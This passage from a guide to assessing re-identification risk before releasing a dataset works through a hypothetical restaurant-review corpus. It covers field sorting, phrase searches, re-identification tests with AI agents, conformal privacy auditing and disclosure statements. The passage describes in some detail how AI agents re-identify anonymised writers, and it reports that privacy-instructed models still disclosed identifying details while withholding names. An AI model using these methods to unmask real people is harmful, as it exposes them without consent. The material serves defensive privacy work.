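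The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, did not accept the new definition. Its negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing one and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The position is not law, because the Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a text. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

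The EDPB's guidelines were also still a draft in early December 2026, after the consultation closed on 30 October. Even the final version will not bind the courts, but the definition and the judgments it is based on already apply.

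## Carrying out an assessment and writing the statement

Suppose the research group that collected the Port Ellery reviews wants to publish its dataset in December 2026. The dataset contains 240,000 reviews by 100,000 people, 30,000 photos and labels from 40 annotators. The group copied the reviews from a public website, where most of them remain. It should start with the easiest checks, because one of them may be enough to show whether the dataset can identify individuals.

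### Listing the people and sorting the fields

The group first lists everyone the data describes: the reviewers, the people they mention, the people in the photos and the annotators. It needs to assess separately whether people in each category can be identified. Some business owners belong on the list too. Utrecht University gives the example of a Dutch farm's business number, which anyone can use to look up an address that is often the farmer's home. A small guesthouse that serves dinner poses the same problem.

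Next, the group sorts the fields. Utrecht University's checks are a practical guide. They cover whether a value names someone, singles someone out, supports an inference about someone or can be linked to other records, and whether anyone still holds a key that reverses the codes.

| Field | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator code | Direct identifier | The labour platform's own worker code |
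| Photo | Direct identifier | Faces, and possibly coordinates in the file |
| Text | Both types | May contain names, jobs, illnesses and family details |
| Restaurant | Indirect identifier | Leads to the page with the original review |
| Date | Indirect identifier | Matches booking lists and birthdays |
| Star rating | Weak indirect identifier | Helps only to narrow a short list |
| Reviewer code | Depends on its origin | Direct if copied from the website; if random, it still joins one person's reviews |

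### Listing what outsiders could match

For each indirect identifier, the group writes down where somebody could find the same value beside a name. The ICO recommends considering recorded information first, because it is easier to establish what is on record than what a particular person knows. Its examples include the electoral roll, press archives, genealogy websites and anonymous data released by other organisations. For restaurant reviews, the most important source is the review website, followed by social media and employers' staff pages.

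The group cannot inspect the restaurant's booking records or find out what the reviewer's colleagues remember. Both still belong on the list, because they show which attackers the later tests do not cover.

### Counting unique combinations

k-anonymity cannot cover the text, but counting combinations still shows which columns to coarsen. The group counts how many reviews are the only ones for their restaurant and date. Suppose a restaurant has 40 reviews spread evenly over three years. If the dataset divides those years into m periods, the chance that none of the other 39 reviews falls in the same period as a given one is

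(1 − 1/m)^39

| Date published as | Periods | Reviews unique for their restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1,095 | 96% |
| Month | 36 | 33% |
| Year | 3 | Practically none |

Publishing only the year still narrows the search to about 13 reviews per restaurant. Anyone can open the restaurant's page, read them and pick out the one that mentions a birthday, a coeliac and a rude waiter. The group therefore has to hide the restaurant's name as well, even if it rewrites the text.

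### Searching for sentences and pictures

The group now picks 300 reviewers at random, takes an eight-word phrase without names from each person's reviews and searches for it in quotation marks. These searches take ten hours in total, at two minutes each. The group also runs a sample of the photos through a reverse image search.

Suppose 174 of the phrases lead to the original review and its account name. Anyone with a browser can then trace more than half of the reviewers, so the group has no reason to test the original wording further. A low number would have been less conclusive, because search engines do not cover every page, and some websites have their own search boxes that might find reviews they miss.

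The group prepares a safer version. It drops the photos and reviewer codes, replaces each restaurant's name with a type and region, and shortens each date to the year. A language model rewrites the reviews to remove identifying details. The group then has to check how well this worked.

### Running a re-identification test

*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* distinguishes an intruder who starts with a record and looks for the person from one who starts with a known person and looks for their record.

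To test the first, the group gives AI agents web search and a copy of the review website, and has them try to identify 300 randomly chosen reviewers. It should sample reviewers rather than reviews, because sampling reviews would over-represent prolific reviewers. To test the second, it could recruit reviewers who each bring a colleague, and ask each colleague to find the reviewer they know in the data. Few groups will do this much testing, but those that don't should say so in the documentation.

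The choice of agent can greatly change the result. In Wen and Li's comparison of edits, GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from April 2025, identified 42.0% of the speakers in the unedited interviews when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. At least one model had already identified the speaker in each of these interviews, so the gap between the models is more informative than either figure.

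A model's refusal to answer is also easy to mistake for evidence that the dataset is safe. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared redaction tools in *RAT-Bench*, using GPT-4.1 as the attacker after finding that GPT-5 often refused to guess. Wen and Li found that models told to protect privacy still described the speaker's distinguishing details in 58% of the responses that withheld a name. The group should therefore read the agents' search records and count a case as a match if the right person appears there.

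The reviewers never agreed to let anyone try to identify them, so a research ethics committee should approve the test first. Wen and Li, whose university approved their study, released no identifying information from their search of real interviews because a match could expose a participant or implicate someone unrelated. The group can go further by stopping each search once the agent has a name, checking the name against the group's own list of accounts, and then deleting it. The colleagues' test needs consent from both the reviewer and the colleague. Running an open-weight model on the group's own computers avoids sending unpublished reviews to an AI company, although the web searches still reveal fragments of them.

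### What no matches in 300 means

Suppose the agents identify nobody. As in the earlier example of checking 300 reviews for mentions of health, the group can be about 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). That would still be 1,000 of the 100,000 reviewers. Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit:

| People tested, none identified | Identifiable people who could remain among 100,000 |
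|---|---|
| 100 | About 3,000 |
| 300 | About 1,000 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 3,000 | About 100 |

If exactly one reviewer were identifiable, the group would have to test 95,000 people for a 95% chance of including that person. Sampling therefore cannot show that a dataset is safe for everyone in it, which is what the EU's draft guidelines require.

At the 3.4% rate that Wen and Li found in Anthropic's interviews, a sample of 300 would contain about ten matches, so finding none is good evidence that the rewritten reviews are safer than those interviews. But the limit of 1,000 applies only to attackers no stronger than the agents in the test. If a better agent could find twice as many people, the limit would be 2,000.

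The group also learns little from a random sample about small sets of people at high risk. Suppose 2,000 reviewers mention their job. A random sample of 300 would include about six of them. If the group instead tests 300 of those 2,000 separately and finds no match, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 18 of the 2,000 are identifiable to the same agents.

### Conformal privacy auditing

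A sample gives a rate for the whole dataset, but the group may also want to know which reviews are most exposed. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, propose a method that produces a list of candidates for each document. The list contains the right person with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and a short list means that the attacker has nearly identified them. The method has four steps:

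1. The auditor assembles a pool of candidates, such as the accounts on the review website, and chooses an attacker, a program that assigns each candidate a probability of being the author.
2. The auditor runs the attacker on documents whose authors are on file. Each document's score is the probability assigned to the true author plus the probabilities of all candidates ranked higher.
3. With 99 such documents and a target of 95%, the auditor takes the 95th smallest score as the cut-off.
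4. For a new document, the auditor adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranking and keeps every candidate whose running total is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 90%, and the attacker gives four accounts probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. The running totals are 60%, 85%, 95% and 100%, so the list contains the first two accounts.

The guarantee holds because, if the new document is of the same kind as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. In 95 of those places, its score is no higher than the cut-off, so the true author is on the list. In general, with n documents and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the score in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

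The argument holds only if the pool includes the true author, the attacker stays the same, and new documents resemble the old ones. The 95% is an average, so the lists may miss people with unusual records more often. Huang and colleagues tested what happens when the conditions fail. They set the cut-off for an attacker with ten known posts by each blogger, then gave the attacker only one. The lists contained the right blogger 83.5% of the time instead of 95%. In another test they cut the pool to 50 candidates, which excluded the right person in 16% of cases, and the lists contained the right person only 84% of the time.

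Otherwise the lists came close to the target, and their length depended heavily on what the attacker knew. For the 1,268 European court judgments in the Text Anonymization Benchmark, when the attacker had only basic facts about each case, the median list contained all 1,268 candidates. With keywords from each case, the median list had one candidate. In a version of the judgments meant to hide indirect identifiers, it had four.

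A long list does not prove that a document is safe. In a test on descriptions of fictional people, with about 400 candidates, the median list contained 169.5 names, yet the attacker's first guess was right half the time. The cut-off has to be loose enough to include the right person for most of the difficult documents, which also lengthens the lists for easy ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that publishers could withhold documents whose lists are shorter than some minimum, but a publisher with a minimum of 100 would have released most of these descriptions.

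For the review dataset, the method is most useful for comparing versions, for example to see how much longer the lists become after rewriting. The group should report both the length of the lists and how often the first guess was right.

### Choosing what to release

Each way of reducing the risk costs some usefulness:

| Choice | Main protection | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Drop photos and reviewer codes | Hides faces and stops readers joining one person's reviews | Research on images and on individual writers |
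| Coarsen dates and places | Hides a review among others from the same year and region | Seasonal patterns and comparisons between restaurants |
| Rewrite the text | Prevents exact searches and removes many clues | The writers' own wording and some of the facts |
| Publish synthetic reviews | Leaves out the real reviews | Rare experiences, and certainty that patterns are real |
| Restrict access | Keeps the data from most strangers | Easy reuse and independent checks |
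| Do not release | Protects everyone unless the files leak | All reuse |

Dropping the reviewer codes creates a problem for developers, who use them to keep one person's reviews from appearing in both the training data and the test data. If the same person's reviews are in both, software may score well by recognising the writer. The group can solve this by dividing the reviews into the two sets itself before it deletes the codes.

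Redacting the original text is a weak alternative to rewriting it, although it would keep more of the wording. Krčo and colleagues tested redaction on conversations that a model wrote about invented people, whose characteristics were drawn from US census data. Each conversation mentioned one direct and five indirect identifiers. They counted a person as re-identified if an attacker recovered the direct identifier, or enough indirect ones for a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the US population. After Microsoft's Presidio redacted the text, 41% of people were still re-identifiable when the identifiers were in standard form, and 77% when they were in unusual forms such as slang. With GPT-4.1 and a redaction prompt from Anthropic, the rates were 26% and 58%. The researchers chose people whom the five indirect identifiers would almost certainly identify, so ordinary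 reviewers would be at less risk.

Language also matters. In a smaller test with identifiers in standard form, the rate after Presidio was 48% in English but 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. With GPT-4.1, it stayed between 24% and 26% in all three languages.

Rewriting works better if the group knows which types of identifier to remove. Krčo and colleagues also tested the rewriting method of Staab and colleagues. When they gave it a complete list of these types, 2% of people remained re-identifiable from standard identifiers, compared with 44% when they gave it a third of the list. Sorting fields and listing outside sources first is therefore worth the effort.

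A single request to a chatbot is not enough to protect speakers' identities. Li and colleagues tried one detailed prompt that specified what to change and what to keep, and agents still matched 23 to 33 of the 53 interviews, not many fewer than after Presidio. Their own method, AURA, protected far more of the speakers but lost about a quarter of the information they measured. That loss might be acceptable for software that distinguishes praise from complaint.

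Publishing synthetic reviews would avoid releasing anyone's actual text, but the language model that generates them can memorise and repeat passages from its training data. Training the model with differential privacy limits this. Krčo and colleagues describe the results as promising in simple settings, with a difficult trade-off between privacy and usefulness. The method also needs many documents, which this group has. Details that only a few people mention, such as how restaurants treat coeliacs, are the most likely to be lost.

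The ICO points out that restricted access lets the group share more detail because the group keeps control over who sees the data and on what terms. A licence alone gives weaker protection. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) notes that creators cannot enforce a licence's terms once others have a copy of the data. The group can avoid handing out copies by having researchers work on the group's own computers without downloading anything, but this takes staff time and may exclude people without institutional backing.

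Another option is to publish only web addresses. According to *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* (2024), creators of news datasets increasingly do this, probably for legal reasons, although copies made at different times can differ because pages change. For a dataset of reviews, this would keep deleted reviews out of later copies, but every link would lead straight to the reviewer's account.

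The group's best choice is probably to publish the rewritten reviews and share the originals only with vetted researchers. If the tests had gone badly, it could still have published totals and shared nothing else.

### Withdrawn datasets stay in circulation

Researchers may keep using a dataset after its creators withdraw it, so the group can't rely on withdrawal to fix a problem found after publication. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined the use of MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's surveillance dataset after their creators withdrew them in 2019. In a 20% sample of the relevant papers, researchers had used MS-Celeb-1M or something derived from it 54 times in papers published in 2020, and the Duke data 73 times. That suggests roughly 270 and 365 uses in total in the year after withdrawal.

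MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two other websites. Peng and colleagues could not find the original Duke dataset, but two derived datasets still contained its images. MS-Celeb-1M was licensed only for non-commercial research, but just 3 of 21 online collections of models trained on it repeated that condition. A dataset can also have many copies and adaptations. In Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Narayanan mentions at least 20 new datasets built from Labeled Faces in the Wild alone.

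Later evidence is mixed. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. Use may have declined, but the two studies searched in different ways, and neither could count private copies. Hong and colleagues report that the creators of LAION-5B took the dataset down in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material, and released a version without the detected links in August 2024. By then, companies had already trained commercial models on the original, and the corrected dataset does not change those models.

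*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes six prominent dataset withdrawals. In three of them, the creators gave no reason, so researchers who find a copy may not know to avoid it. A clear notice explaining the reason would probably help, though it would not remove existing copies.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because it does little about the underlying problems. Outsiders also need the data to study systems trained on it. When people are identifiable, a reasonable compromise is to end public downloads and keep a copy for approved auditors. For a new dataset, it is safer to begin with restricted access and widen it later, because the group can reverse a restricted release but not a public one.

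### A weak statement and a strong one

The group could describe its rewritten dataset like this:

> This dataset contains no personal data. The reviews were already public, and we have removed all identifying information.

A stronger statement for the same dataset would be:

> Some people in this dataset may be identifiable, either from the dataset alone or in combination with other data. The dataset contains rewritten versions of 240,000 restaurant reviews by 100,000 people. We copied the originals from a public website in 2025 without asking the writers, and most are still online. Many reviews also mention staff, relatives or other diners. We removed account names, reviewer codes, photos and restaurant names, and kept only the year of each review. A language model rewrote the text to remove details such as jobs and towns, but probably missed some. Random codes still link the labels given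 by each of our 40 annotators, who agreed to this. In November 2026, two AI agents with web search and a copy of the website tried to identify 300 randomly chosen reviewers, and 300 of the 2,000 who had mentioned their job. They identified nobody, but as many as 1,000 reviewers could still be identifiable to these agents, and more to better ones. The appendix lists the models and settings. We did not test whether colleagues, relatives or restaurant staff could recognise a reviewer, or whether the people mentioned in reviews are identifiable. We ask users not to try to identify anyone. Removal requests can be sent to the address below. We reply within a week, but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. We will repeat the test by May 2027.

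The weak statement opens with a legal conclusion that the group's tests cannot support. The strong one answers the datasheet's factual question instead.

Because the original reviews are already public, a reader could compare the rewritten reviews with them, so the phrase "already public" is less reassuring than it sounds. The strong version also discloses that nobody asked the writers.

A statement that lists what the group removed and what it kept lets readers notice a danger that the group missed. For example, someone who holds other labels by the same annotators may realise that the two sets can be matched. Readers cannot check a claim that "all identifying information" was removed. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a collection of posts from a platform for AI agents, is a good published example. It states that names, contact details and credentials were removed by searching for patterns,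 and that author identifiers were kept. It also includes a promise to acknowledge removal requests within 24 hours and act on them within 30 days.

The test result needs its date, its sample sizes and a description of the attacker. Without them, "they identified nobody" would sound like proof that nobody is identifiable. The sentence about colleagues and relatives is just as important, because they are the people most likely to recognise a reviewer and the agents could not substitute for them.

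The statement promises to repeat the test, so its conclusion holds only until the new test is due. The ICO recommends a new assessment when new attacks appear or when someone releases data that could be matched with the dataset. Six months is a short interval, but the two models in Wen and Li's comparison were only 15 months apart.

The strong statement could help an attacker by revealing that some jobs and towns remain in the text, although an attacker would probably look for these anyway. In the public documentation, the group should still describe only the types of detail that may remain, without examples or record numbers.
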